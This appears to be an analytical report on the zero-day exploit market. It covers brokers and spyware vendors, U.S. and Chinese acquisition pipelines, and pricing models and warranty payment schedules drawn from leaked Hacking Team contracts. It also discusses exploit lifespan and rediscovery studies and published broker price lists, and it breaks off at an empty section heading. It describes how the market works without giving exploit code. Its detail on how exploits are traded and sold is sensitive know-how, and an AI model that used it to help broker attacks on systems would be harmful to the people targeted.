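# The size of the zero-day exploit market and its harm compared with surveillance and filtering exports

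## What is sold, who sells it and who buys it

The zero-day exploit market is the trade in working code that breaks into phones, computers and servers through flaws the software's makers do not yet know about. Researchers find the flaws, brokers and specialist firms buy and sell the code, and the final customers are mostly intelligence agencies, armed forces and police. The trade is largely legal and almost entirely secret. It has a reputation as a dangerous part of the arms business, and this report compares it with a trade that seems less dramatic, the sale of equipment that lets a government watch or block traffic on its own country's networks. Zero-days, exploits and spyware are different goods with different sellers, although journalists and officials often use the terms interchangeably.

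### Flaws, exploits and chains

A vulnerability is a software defect that can be used to break into a system, like a flaw in a widely used door lock that lets the bolt slide back without a key under certain conditions. As long as the software's maker is unaware of the defect, it is a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Using a vulnerability requires an exploit, which is working code that uses the defect to gain access to or control of a system. An exploit is like a tool that slides the bolt back quietly, every time, on every version of the lock.

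An exploit chain is a set of exploits that together take over a well-defended device, each using a defect in a different layer of its defences. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that attackers now often need a chain to achieve anything against a modern, enterprise-grade system. A recent example is BlueMoon, a kit that combines zero-days in Google's Chrome browser and in Windows. Several espionage groups were using it by September, according to Arghire (2026) in *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days*.

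Eventually the software vendor learns of the vulnerability and releases a patch. The vulnerability is then an n-day, meaning that it is public or already patched but still usable on systems whose owners have not installed the patch. Many never do. DeSombre Bernsen says zero-days are not the main way into computer systems, because n-days and deceptive emails are cheaper and often good enough. She compares a zero-day exploit to an F-35 fighter and an n-day to a commercial drone.

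The lock comparison fails in two ways that matter for the trade. The seller of an exploit keeps a perfect copy, so a buyer who is promised exclusivity has to trust the seller. A software maker can also send a fix to millions of devices within days of learning about a flaw, so an exploit can suddenly lose most of its value.

### From the researcher to the government

A researcher starts by reading someone else's code for mistakes. After finding one, the researcher has to establish whether it can do anything useful, whether it works reliably, and whether it works on more than one version of the product. Testing follows, and the longer it takes, the more likely the maker is to find and fix the flaw. People in the trade told DeSombre Bernsen that an exploit for a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. Several of them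 independently guessed that the number of people worldwide who consistently produce such exploits is in the low hundreds.

Intelligence agencies do not advertise for exploit suppliers, and a researcher who has never worked for a government rarely knows which official to approach. Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, or arrange the sale for a commission. They mainly provide contacts and some trust, in a business where neither buyer nor seller can easily check the other. Boutique developers also do engineering. They combine a researcher's exploit with others they build or buy to get through each layer of a target's security, and they keep the exploits working as the software vendor changes its product.

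In the United States at least, large defence contractors such as L3Harris and RTX sit above the small firms. Besides technical skill, they have the cash to survive long gaps between sales, staff with security clearances, and accounts that satisfy government auditors. Small firms struggle with all of this, and foreigners generally cannot hold American clearances, so their work tends to reach American agencies through extra middlemen, each of whom takes a cut.

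Among the final buyers, some agencies can build an operation around a single exploit. Others lack the engineers to do so, and spyware vendors sell them a complete product for breaking into devices and extracting data. In the lock example, the police officer now only types in an address and receives photographs of the inside of the flat.

Finished products are also sold through middlemen. The Atlantic Council's 2026 *Mythical Beasts* brief, which draws on roundtables with people in the business, distinguishes these resellers from brokers, who usually trade single components. Resellers obtain rights to a finished product, rebrand it and bundle it with training and technical support. They also let buyers and makers avoid dealing directly with each other. In 2018 Bangladesh, which bans direct trade with Israel, acquired Israeli surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand.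 In Mexico, intermediaries selling the Israeli spyware Pegasus wrote contracts vague enough to hide both the product and its maker.

It is unclear how much middlemen add to the final price. Participants in the Atlantic Council roundtables described a mark-up of 10 to 15 percent at each resale, while a former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a bug's price can rise at least sevenfold between an uninformed researcher and the final customer. Both can be true, but with resale mark-ups alone, a sevenfold rise would take about fourteen resales at 15 percent each. Most of the difference presumably comes from engineering added along the way and from sellers who do not know what their work is worth. Both studies rely heavily on anonymous interviews, and many of the people describing the middlemen's margins are the ones who have to pay them.

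### Three markets for one flaw

Software flaws are sold in three markets. In the white market, software makers pay researchers rewards, known as bug bounties, for reporting flaws. This market also includes some outside programmes, such as the security firm Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and passes them to the makers for repair. The gray market is largely legal but secretive, and its final buyers are mostly governments and their contractors. In the criminal market, the buyers are thieves and extortionists.

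A researcher can offer the same flaw in all three markets because the information a software maker needs to fix it also helps police or criminals exploit it. A software maker needs only a convincing demonstration, whereas an intelligence agency wants a polished exploit and the seller's silence. The gray market pays better largely because of that silence, since reporting a flaw to the maker leads to a patch that makes the flaw useless to everyone else.

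A gray-market sale leaves the flaw unpatched, so someone else can find it or the seller can sell it again. Roundtable participants told the Atlantic Council's researchers that some brokers and resellers sell one exploit to several vendors. Buyers can seldom prove this, because two researchers sometimes find the same vulnerability independently (rediscovery), and a dishonest seller can claim that this is what happened.

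### The firms

The companies named most often in this market play different roles. VUPEN, a French company, found zero-days in major software and sold them to police and intelligence agencies until it closed in 2015. Its founders then started Zerodium in Washington, which became famous for publishing a price list. An advertised price is only the most a buyer says it will pay. Zerodium ceased business in 2025. Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, is another broker with public price lists. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, says it serves only Russian customers, state and private.

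Azimuth was a small Australian firm that wrote exploits for Western governments. It became part of Trenchant, the exploit-writing arm of L3Harris. An executive later stole exploits from Trenchant to sell to a Russian broker. Israel's NSO Group sells Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone and copies its contents without the customer ever needing to see an exploit.

These firms are only the visible part of the market. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, puts the spyware market at more than 500 entities in over 40 countries. The number of entities is a poor guide to how many exploits are sold, because one exploit may pass through a researcher, two brokers and a vendor before a government buys it. Adding up the revenue of all four would count the same exploit four times.

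### American buying and Chinese collecting

In the market described so far, sellers can refuse to sell. DeSombre Bernsen's study compares the American version of this market with a Chinese system in which the state can require people to hand over the vulnerabilities they find.

American agencies that buy exploits prize stealth and reliability and pay for long testing, and their paperwork steers contracts towards big firms. They must also put each vulnerability they buy through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw for use, though an agency with a pressing need can obtain a waiver. The small companies that write exploits for the United States and its closest allies hire in Europe and South America as well as at home. The biggest American technology companies make hacking harder for everyone,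 including their own government, by patching quickly and hunting for exploits in use.

The Chinese state began closing off its domestic supply about a decade ago. In 2016 authorities shut down a popular platform for reporting vulnerabilities and arrested its founders. In 2018 they effectively barred Chinese hackers from competing abroad. A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, started the same year, and its organisers send the winning flaws to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police. Regulations introduced in 2021 require flaws to be reported to the government within 48 hours of discovery, according to *China’s Approach to Software Vulnerabilities Reporting* (Lostri, Cary and del Rosso, 2023). That paper describes the 48-hour rule as a duty on researchers, while DeSombre Bernsen describes it as a duty on software companies operating in China, including foreign ones. Either way, the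 state learns of a flaw at about the time the maker does, and often well before a patch exists. An Alibaba engineer who found a critical flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software, reported it to the American foundation that maintains it instead of to Chinese regulators. The regulators responded by suspending a partnership with Alibaba for six months.

Chinese agencies also buy exploits. Provincial and city police bureaus contract directly with local hacking firms, which often carry out the break-ins themselves rather than just supplying the tools. The state's bargaining power keeps prices down. Officials also worry less about getting caught, so they keep using an exploit for longer. DeSombre Bernsen's main example is the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, a common email server. One Chinese group was exploiting the flaw two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft,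 other Chinese groups joined in before there was a patch, and mass exploitation followed a day after the patch appeared. She takes this as a sign that elite teams get a zero-day first and weaker ones get it later. She leaves open whether the first group found the flaw independently or somehow obtained the researcher's work.

Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, calls the American half of this picture excellent and the Chinese half less insightful, because it records what Americans think about China rather than what Chinese experts know. That seems right. The reporting rules and the contests are on the public record, but the claim that hacking groups share exploits is inferred from the timing of attacks.

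The evidence for a Chinese stockpile is also indirect. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* notes that China's observed use of zero-days has fallen since 2023 while its capacity to discover and manage vulnerabilities has grown, and concludes that China is saving exploits for later. It may be, but observed use would also fall if attackers had become better at hiding. China's ten biggest national hacking contests draw over 11,000 participants on average, yet an ETH Zurich study summarised in War on the Rocks finds that the state relies on a relatively small pool of elite civilian hackers to uncover the important flaws.

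The systems also overlap. Chinese researchers supplied 27 percent of the vulnerabilities reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. In 2021 the United States blacklisted COSEINC, a Singaporean exploit firm, probably for selling to the Chinese government.

### Three layers of product

The most common mistake in arguments about "cyber weapons" is to treat different kinds of goods as the same. A raw exploit is a component that takes skill to use. Spyware is a finished product, usually containing exploits, and it lets agencies hack phones even if they could never have developed the means themselves. For this reason, a 2021 Atlantic Council report singled out firms selling ready-made access as a significant route by which hacking capabilities spread. American rules already treat exploits and spyware differently: a single exploit goes through the equities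 process, while a 2023 executive order restricts the government's use of commercial spyware that poses security risks or that foreign governments could misuse.

Network surveillance and filtering equipment needs no exploit. It uses deep packet inspection, which examines the content and patterns of network traffic as it passes in order to record, slow or block it, much as a machine in a postal sorting office might read the envelopes, open some and discard others. The telephone or internet company installs the equipment itself, on government orders or for its own purposes. A patch from Apple can stop a spyware vendor from breaking in until it finds another way, but no patch removes a filter from a national network.

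Products in all three layers can be dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses, and governments often require a licence to export them. A security firm can use an exploit to test a client's defences. Deep packet inspection equipment can manage congestion on an internet provider's network or block a newspaper. An export official therefore has to consider the customer as well as the product, but middlemen make the customer hard to identify. The spyware vendor QuaDream set up a separate company in 2017 to sell its product outside Israel and avoid the European Union's dual-use export rules.

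The size of a market does not show how much harm it does. Turnover measures what buyers pay, so it rises when a broker adds a margin, even though the exploit can do no more than before. It also leaves out the flaws that Chinese companies are required to report. Harm depends on whom the customer targets and what happens to them, and a seller is accountable only for counterfactual harm, which would not have happened without the sale. A government may pay a great deal for an exploit chain and keep it unused until a patch makes it worthless. The Exchange flaw, however, was already a patched n-day with little market value when attackers began using it en masse.

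## Working out what an exploit is worth

An exploit's price depends largely on how long the underlying flaw will stay secret, which neither buyer nor seller can know. The code is also easy to copy, so a buyer who has seen it no longer needs the seller. Much of an exploit contract is meant to make a sale possible despite these problems.

### Selling a secret

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes the trade from the seller's side. Charlie Miller had worked for five years at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and then tried to sell two exploits. He had trouble proving that he had anything to sell. A demonstration on the seller's own computer proves little, because the seller could have tampered with it. If the demonstration is on the buyer's computer, the buyer can record the attack and reconstruct it. Even describing the flaw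 can reveal too much. If a seller says that it affects every version of a program after 3.21a, a competent buyer will look at what changed in that release and may find the flaw without paying.

Miller suggests some partial remedies. The two sides can meet in person, with the buyer installing fresh software on the seller's hardware and the seller taking the hardware home afterwards. The seller can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the exploit that reveals nothing about it. The seller can later use the hash to prove they had the exploit, which protects their claim to the discovery but doesn't ensure payment. Finally, a cheated seller can publish the flaw, which makes both the stolen copy and their own worthless.

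Miller's own sale only just went through. In June 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux server program, but a dispute with the NSA over whether it was classified delayed him until July 2006. A friend with government contacts then offered the exploit to several agencies for a 10 percent commission. One organisation offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller thought he had asked for too little, but it would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. He handed over the code so that the agency could try to make it work. Two weeks later it was still trying, and he was nervous enough to post a hash of the exploit on a public mailing list, disguised as an unrelated message. After the agency had held the exploit for 17 days without owing him anything, he settled for $50,000 regardless of the result. Giving up $30,000 to remove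 the condition made sense if he thought the agency's chance of success was below about five in eight, even ignoring the risk that the flaw would be patched in the meantime.

Miller's other sale failed. An acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint on 20 January 2007 and asked for help selling it. Miller guessed that it might fetch $50,000 from a government or $20,000 from a company, received offers as low as $5,000, and agreed on a price of $12,000 with a foreign security firm. Then he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw on 13 February, 24 days after its discovery. A broker, Adriel Desautels, told him that sales to high-end buyers typically took one to two months and sometimes more than four. At that pace, the patch would have come out before almost any serious buyer completed the purchase.

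### From specification to final payment

Eight years later, thieves broke into Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and published its emails. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used them to reconstruct how the company bought exploits. Much of the process resembled ordinary technology purchasing. But the company's prices are a poor guide to what a rich intelligence agency pays, because it was not a top-tier customer. Many sellers dealt only with governments, and established firms tended to offer it overpriced or second-rate exploits.

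A purchase starts with a specification of which programs and versions the exploit works on, and whether it can escape the "sandbox" that isolates a browser or document reader from the rest of the computer. Omissions can be expensive. In 2014 Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit through Desautels's firm Netragard for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000. In testing, the exploit failed on 64-bit Windows 8.1. Netragard pointed out that the specification didn't include Windows 8.1. The developer offered to add it for another $30,000, but Hacking Team apparently declined.

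The buyer then tests the exploit and accepts or rejects it. Hacking Team had three days to test its first purchase from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer. It offered to fly him to Milan to watch, but he trusted the company to run the tests without him. The broker Vulnerabilities Brokerage International (VBI) allowed two weeks. Hacking Team still appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from LEO Impact Security.

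*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the American research institute RAND, reports that some developers run an exploit about a thousand times on each configuration they can think of. An exploit can still pass every honest test and fail in use, because a laboratory seldom reproduces the target's real network, language settings and traffic.

After acceptance the buyer pays in stages, and the later payments work as a warranty. If the software maker patches the flaw early, the buyer stops paying. The schedules in Tsyrklevich's account varied, but all of them left the seller with some of the risk:

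| Deal | Price | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toropov, Flash exploit, October 2013 | $45,000 | $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000 in successive months | Adobe patched the flaw in April 2015 |
| Toropov, Flash exploit, January 2014 | $40,000 | $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000 in successive months | Flaw still secret when the emails leaked in 2015 |
| Toropov, Flash exploit, April 2015 | $39,000 | 60%, 20% and 20% in successive months | Patched within a month; Toropov supplied a free replacement |
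| Netragard's contract, purchases above $40,000 | Varies | 50%, 25% and 25%, reduced in proportion if a patch comes early | Standard terms |
| VBI, Windows exploit, from December 2013 | $95,000, down from $150,000 | 50% at once, then 12.5% in each of four months | Sale apparently never completed |

Before the April 2015 sale, Toropov had proposed a different warranty, under which Hacking Team would pay him in full at once and he would provide another exploit if a patch arrived within two months. Hacking Team was wary of paying everything up front, so it kept the staged payments. When the patch came, Toropov gave the company a replacement anyway.

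Maintenance is harder to see in the emails. A software update can break an exploit even when the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw, and someone then has to adapt the exploit's code. Some developers lease exploits instead of selling them. Ablon and Bogart describe a typical lease as exclusive and lasting about two years, often with an option to renew. This arrangement presumably gives the developer a reason to keep the code working. Other developers sell outright because they can't check what a customer does with a leased copy.

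Buyers also pay the broker's commission, which was included in VBI's $95,000 price. Hacking Team believed that firms such as VUPEN bought most of their exploits from others and passed on the cost. It tried to avoid these intermediaries by recruiting a researcher, Eugene Ching, at a hacking conference in Singapore. It paid him about $60,000 for a year's consulting and a bonus of about $20,000 for a Windows exploit that worked from inside browser sandboxes. The total was less than VBI wanted for a single Windows exploit of the same general kind, but Hacking Team also took the risk that Ching would find nothing.

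### The value of an uncertain life

For a buyer, an exploit is worth the benefit it brings each month, multiplied by the probability that it still works in that month, summed over time, less the cost of maintenance:

V = p₀b₀ + p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + … − M

Here b₀ is the benefit in the month of purchase and p₀ is the probability that the exploit works in that month, b₁ and p₁ are the same quantities one month later, and so on. M is the expected cost of maintenance. If the benefit is a constant b and the chance of a patch each month is a constant h, the sum before maintenance is b/h. An exploit that brings in $10,000 a month and has a 10 percent chance of being patched each month is worth $100,000. Halving that chance doubles the value. At the original 10 percent, spending $2,000 a month on maintenance reduces the value to $80,000.

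The benefit, b, is the hardest part to estimate. It should count only what the exploit adds over the buyer's next-best method, so if a deceptive email or an n-day would get into the same computer, b is close to zero however rare the exploit is. When the benefit arrives depends on the buyer. A police force with one suspect and one week gets nearly all its benefit in the first month and has little reason to pay for an exploit that will keep working for years, while an agency building a stockpile cares about little besides how long the exploit will work.

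The same arithmetic puts a price on staged payments. Suppose a seller agrees to $100,000, split 50/25/25 over successive months, with the first payment on acceptance and a 10 percent monthly chance of patching. The seller is sure of $50,000. The next $25,000 arrives with probability 0.9 and the last $25,000 with probability 0.81:

$50,000 + 0.9 × $25,000 + 0.81 × $25,000 = $92,750

The warranty costs the seller $7,250 on average, before any discount for having to wait for payment. VBI's schedule, which spreads half the money over four further months, would reduce the expected payment to about $88,700 for the same price.

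Toropov's proposal looks shrewd by this measure. If the risk of a patch is 10 percent a month, the chance of one within two months is 19 percent. The seller then does better with full payment and a promised replacement than with the 50/25/25 split, as long as a replacement costs him less than about 38 percent of the price. Toropov was selling copies to several customers, so he could offer another item from his catalogue as the replacement. That would cost him almost nothing unless Hacking Team would otherwise have paid for it.

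### One customer or several

Toropov charged about three times as much for exclusive rights as for a non-exclusive copy, so Tsyrklevich infers that Toropov probably resold his exploits often. VBI, by contrast, wanted $105,000 for exclusive rights to a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for a non-exclusive copy. At VBI's prices, two non-exclusive sales bring in more than one exclusive sale.

Selling an exploit to more customers brings in more money, but each additional customer makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the exploit being patched each month is 2 percent plus another 2 percentage points for each customer, and that it is worth $4,000 a month to each customer until it is patched.

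| Customers | Monthly chance of patching | Expected life | Most each would pay | Total for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 25 months | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 17 months | $66,700 | $133,300 |
| 3 | 8% | 12.5 months | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 5 | 12% | 8 months | $33,300 | $166,700 |

Revenue rises with every sale, but by less each time, while the life of the exploit falls by two-thirds. The seller earns even more by charging the first customer for exclusivity and then secretly selling more copies.

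It is unclear how much a customer's use shortens an exploit's life. None of the researchers who spoke to Ablon and Bogart thought that a customer had ended the useful life of one of their exploits by using it, though sellers rarely learn what customers do with the code. A customer with poor security can also expose an exploit that others have bought. Two of Toropov's Flash flaws stayed secret until the Hacking Team break-in, when the company's emails became public and any other buyer of the same code lost the use of it.

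*Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020) proposes an auction with two kinds of buyers. Offenders want to use the exploit, and defenders want to fix the flaw, as Google would if the flaw were in its Chrome browser. The seller shows every offender the full exploit before anyone bids. Offenders could then use it without paying, but the seller will eventually give the flaw to the defender, on a date that depends on the bids, so offenders pay to delay that disclosure.

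Time in the model runs from 0, when the exploit is ready for sale, to 1, when it would have become useless anyway. If the defender learns of the flaw at time t, each offender benefits from using the exploit from 0 to t, and the defender benefits from being safe from t to 1. The seller chooses t and the payments to earn as much as possible, while ensuring that no bidder can gain by lying about what the exploit is worth to it and that no honest bidder pays more than it gains.

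The paper's worked example has one offender, who values the exploit at between $80,000 and $200,000 over its whole life, and one defender, who values an immediate fix at between $500 and $15,000. If the true values are $150,000 and $10,000, the seller waits until 97.5 percent of the exploit's life has passed before telling the defender. The offender pays about $102,400 and the defender about $220. The paper's formulas imply that an offender who valued the exploit at less than roughly $101,000 would get nothing, because the seller would tell the defender at once. This threat accounts for most of the seller's revenue, which averages about $79,200 under the optimal rule, compared with about $7,700 in a standard auction design that charges each bidder only for the harm it does to the others.

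It is a clever answer to the demonstration problem, but it's hard to imagine an intelligence agency accepting it. Agencies generally want exclusivity, and they would probably stop dealing with a seller who threatened to report a flaw unless they paid. The model also assumes that an exploit lasts just as long however many offenders use it, so it includes the extra revenue from more customers but not the extra risk.

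### How long exploits last

The formula needs realistic survival probabilities to be useful. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they code-named BUSBY. Governments use many of the group's products. BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive. The researchers searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and other public sources for signs that someone else had found and disclosed each flaw.

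The researchers based their lifespan estimates on 127 of the exploits. Many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016, so they used survival analysis, which is common in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. A quarter of the exploits lost their secrecy within about 18 months of discovery, half within about five years, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. To calculate it, the researchers had to assume that the risk of disclosure stays constant over time, because many of the exploits were still secret. They found no type of flaw or software for which exploits clearly lasted longer, although the sample was probably too small to rule out such differences.

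The 6.9-year figure is how long a flaw stays out of public view, but an exploit can stop working much sooner. The lifespan estimates leave out 21 flaws that programmers removed by accident while rewriting code. Nobody ever announced these flaws, but exploits for them no longer work on current versions. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because of such code changes. A buyer who used 6.9 years in the formula would overpay, unless the target never updates its software.

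Exploits bought from outsiders may not stay secret for long. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits, and seven of them became public after an average of 1.4 years. Seven is a very small sample, and the average leaves out the other two, which ended in code changes, but these nine are the only exploits in the data that BUSBY bought.

BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable vulnerability into a working exploit. They finished 71 percent within a month, though one took 955 days. Ablon and Bogart added about a month for finding the flaw, assumed an annual salary of $150,000 plus 40 percent in overheads, and estimated the labour cost at roughly $30,000 per exploit. They did not count the cost of searches that found nothing. More recently, people in the trade told DeSombre Bernsen that the work takes six to eighteen months full-time, which would cost $105,000 to $315,000 at the same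 rates. The gap must come partly from harder targets and partly from the difference between company records and people's recollections.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart also estimated rediscovery. In a typical year, 5.76 percent of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile became public through someone else's work, and in a typical 90-day period 0.87 percent did. The yearly figure is a median across calendar years for the whole stockpile, including old flaws that had already survived a long time and flaws in abandoned software that will never get a patch. It is therefore not the chance that someone else will find and disclose a new exploit's flaw within twelve months. In the same study's survival table, 21 percent of exploits lost their secrecy in their first year.

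An annual rate of 21 percent is the better starting point for pricing a fresh exploit. It works out at about 2 percent a month, far below the 10 percent in the payment example, and makes the $100,000 staged payment worth about $98,500 to the seller. Buyers who insisted on long warranties either expected worse exploits than BUSBY's or were protecting themselves against sellers who knew that a patch was coming.

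*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery with a different method. It examined 2,679 vulnerability reports, nearly all rated high or critical, and counted how many described a flaw that a different person or team also reported before the fix became public. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14.0 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. It was only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that sample had just 57 reports and the project kept poor records of duplicates. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

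Those are the revised figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported the original range as 15 to 20 percent. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that they had relied on Chrome's own duplicate labels, many of which came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same bug twice. They also withdrew their claim about how many of the NSA's vulnerabilities others would rediscover, since nobody outside the agency knows what it holds.

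The gap between the studies is wider than the yearly rates suggest. Someone else reported 6.9 percent of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report, while BUSBY's stockpile typically lost less than 1 percent in three months. The main reason is probably that the studies covered different kinds of flaws. People who report bugs for rewards often look in the same places with the same tools, including automated programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes. BUSBY's researchers were choosing flaws for exploits that had to last, and they often searched deeper in the code by hand. Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd that fit this explanation. Its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of those one level down.

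The studies also start measuring at different points. Herr and colleagues start when someone reports a flaw, often when a new feature or testing tool has drawn several people to the same code. They stop when it is patched, so they miss anyone who would have found the flaw later. Ablon and Bogart follow each flaw for years but detect a rediscovery only if it becomes public.

Neither method can detect the case that worries governments most, in which two agencies find the same flaw and both keep it secret. Herr and colleagues mention one piece of evidence from a real stockpile. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, someone else had already found and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. That is a rate of 20 percent, but it is based on only five cases, which may not be typical.

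For a seller offering a polished exploit to a government, BUSBY's first-year loss of 21 percent is the closest match, with an extra allowance for code changes. For a shallow browser bug that any bounty hunter might find, the Chrome and Firefox rates are more relevant, and the risk is concentrated in the first few weeks. Both sets of rates are probably too low for an exploit on sale now, because BUSBY's records end in 2016 and the bug reports in 2017, before AI systems could find vulnerabilities on any scale. People did the searching then, with much simpler automated tools than today's.

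## Telling paid prices from advertised ones

Most quoted exploit prices are offers from brokers, and outsiders can't see how often brokers pay the full amount. Payments become public mostly by accident, through a prosecution, a break-in or a seller who talks about a sale. The known payments therefore cover a haphazard mix of goods, and comparing them with the offers takes care.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

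Court records are the best evidence that a buyer paid. Peter Williams, the executive who stole exploits from Trenchant, received $1.3 million under contracts worth up to $4 million, according to the US Department of Justice. But an exploit sale normally reaches court only when something has gone wrong, so these records over-represent stolen exploits and broken deals.

Leaked contracts are nearly as reliable on the amount and often better on the terms, since the people who wrote them didn't expect outsiders to read them. But the contracts that leak are a biased sample. Hacking Team was a second-tier customer, so the prices it paid are probably lower than what American agencies pay. DeSombre Bernsen found that those agencies tend to buy expensive exploits.

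Official disclosures come next, because officials often measure something other than a price. The US Department of Justice said Williams caused a loss of over $35 million, which is about 27 times what he was paid. A company's loss can include future sales to several customers, and a larger loss supports a longer sentence in an American theft case.

Reporting with named sources is weaker evidence still, because the sources are usually sellers or middlemen. Tsyrklevich warns that exploit developers have an incentive to state high prices. The quoted price also depends on which sale the source means. Middlemen add mark-ups, so the researcher who sells an exploit and the agency that ends up buying it can honestly quote very different prices.

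Broker price lists are weaker evidence of payment than any of these. The broker sets the prices, wants researchers to get in touch, and owes nothing until it accepts an exploit. Forum listings are weaker still, because the anonymous seller may have nothing to sell. In April 2026 one seller offered a complete iPhone takeover for $17,000, or from $900 for a non-exclusive copy, according to Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026). Crowdfense was advertising millions for an iPhone takeover that month, so a seller with a working exploit had good reason to go there instead.

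This ranking concerns only whether somebody paid the stated amount. A court record of one unusual sale can still be a worse guide to ordinary prices than a broker's list.

### The published lists

The oldest price list still in wide use is the one the journalist Andy Greenberg published in Forbes in 2012. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* (2022) repeats some of its ranges but warns that many of the most valuable sales probably happen in more secretive places. Guo and colleagues still cited the list in 2020 as evidence of what exploits cost, although by then Zerodium was advertising ten times as much for an attack on a phone.

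Zerodium became known through a promotion in September 2015, when it offered $1 million to anyone who could break into Apple's new iOS 9 (Fortune, 2015). A year later it tripled its standing iPhone price from $500,000 to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016). In 2019 it raised its top Android price above its top iPhone price (9to5Mac, *Exploit market ‘flooded’ with iOS vulnerabilities, driving down their value*, 2019).

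In September 2023, Operation Zero offered between $200,000 and $20 million for iPhone exploits and the same for Android, according to an announcement quoted in *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023). Rival lists at the time stopped at $2.5 million and $3 million, according to SecurityWeek. Crowdfense raised its prices the following year, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes the new figures as prices for exclusive, working capability rather than for a bug.

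Even published price lists seem to be hard to report accurately. *Demystifying the Mythos* gives Crowdfense's 2024 price for a WhatsApp or iMessage exploit as $3 million to $5 million, while Red Hot Cyber, an Italian security site, gives up to $8 million. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which reproduces the list as it stood in April 2026, lists iMessage under the iPhone chain, priced at $5 million to $7 million. TrendAI owns the Zero Day Initiative, which competes with brokers such as Crowdfense for researchers' work.

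| List | iPhone takeover | Android takeover | Other entries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbes, 2012 | $100,000–$250,000 | $30,000–$60,000 | Windows $60,000–$120,000; Adobe Reader $5,000–$30,000 | *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* |
| Zerodium, 2015 | $500,000; $1 million in the promotion | – | – | Reisinger; Fortune |
| Zerodium, September 2019 | $2 million | $2.5 million | WhatsApp or iMessage $1.5 million | 9to5Mac; TrendAI |
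| Crowdfense, 2019 list, as quoted in 2023 | $3 million | $3 million | – | SecurityWeek |
| Operation Zero, September 2023 | $200,000–$20 million | $200,000–$20 million | – | Paganini |
| Crowdfense, 2024 | $5–7 million | Up to $5 million | Safari up to $3.5 million; Chrome up to $3 million | *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* |
| Operation Zero, March 2025 | – | – | Telegram $500,000 to $4 million, by type | SecurityWeek |
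| Advanced Security Solutions, 2025 | – | – | Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp up to $2 million | Red Hot Cyber |
| Crowdfense, April 2026 | $5–7 million | $5 million | Windows $1 million; Cisco or Fortinet firewall $100,000 | TrendAI |

According to press reports from August 2025, Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, cut the company's $20 million offer to $2.5 million. Red Hot Cyber's survey of the market that year still gave the higher figure and dated the offer to 2025, so the cut is best treated as unconfirmed.

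All the broker figures are maximums, and few exploits qualify for them. Mark Dowd, who founded Azimuth and has sold exploits to governments for years, explains why in the interview *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2024). Zerodium's $2.5 million was for a complete Android takeover. A buyer would want to know which makes of phone the exploit works on, whether the attacker can identify the phone before attacking, and what happens if the attacker guesses wrong. If the phone visibly freezes for five minutes, the target may notice. Some attacks need only a phone number, while others need a fake mobile base station near the target. Dowd says almost nothing a broker receives meets the best case on all of these points.

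Dowd's example is Stagefright, a group of flaws in Android's media software that became famous in 2015 because they affected most Android phones. Dowd recalls that leading public researchers spent a long time on them but never produced a stealthy and reliable attack by text message. One version needed something like 2,000 messages and still worked only on some phones. Even a good version would have needed a further exploit to take control of the whole device. Online commentators had assumed that such a flaw must be worth the maximum price.

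Zerodium's terms were similar. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, it said payouts depended on how popular and secure the software was, whether the exploit chain was full or partial, which versions the exploit covered and how reliable it was.

### Why the advertised prices rose

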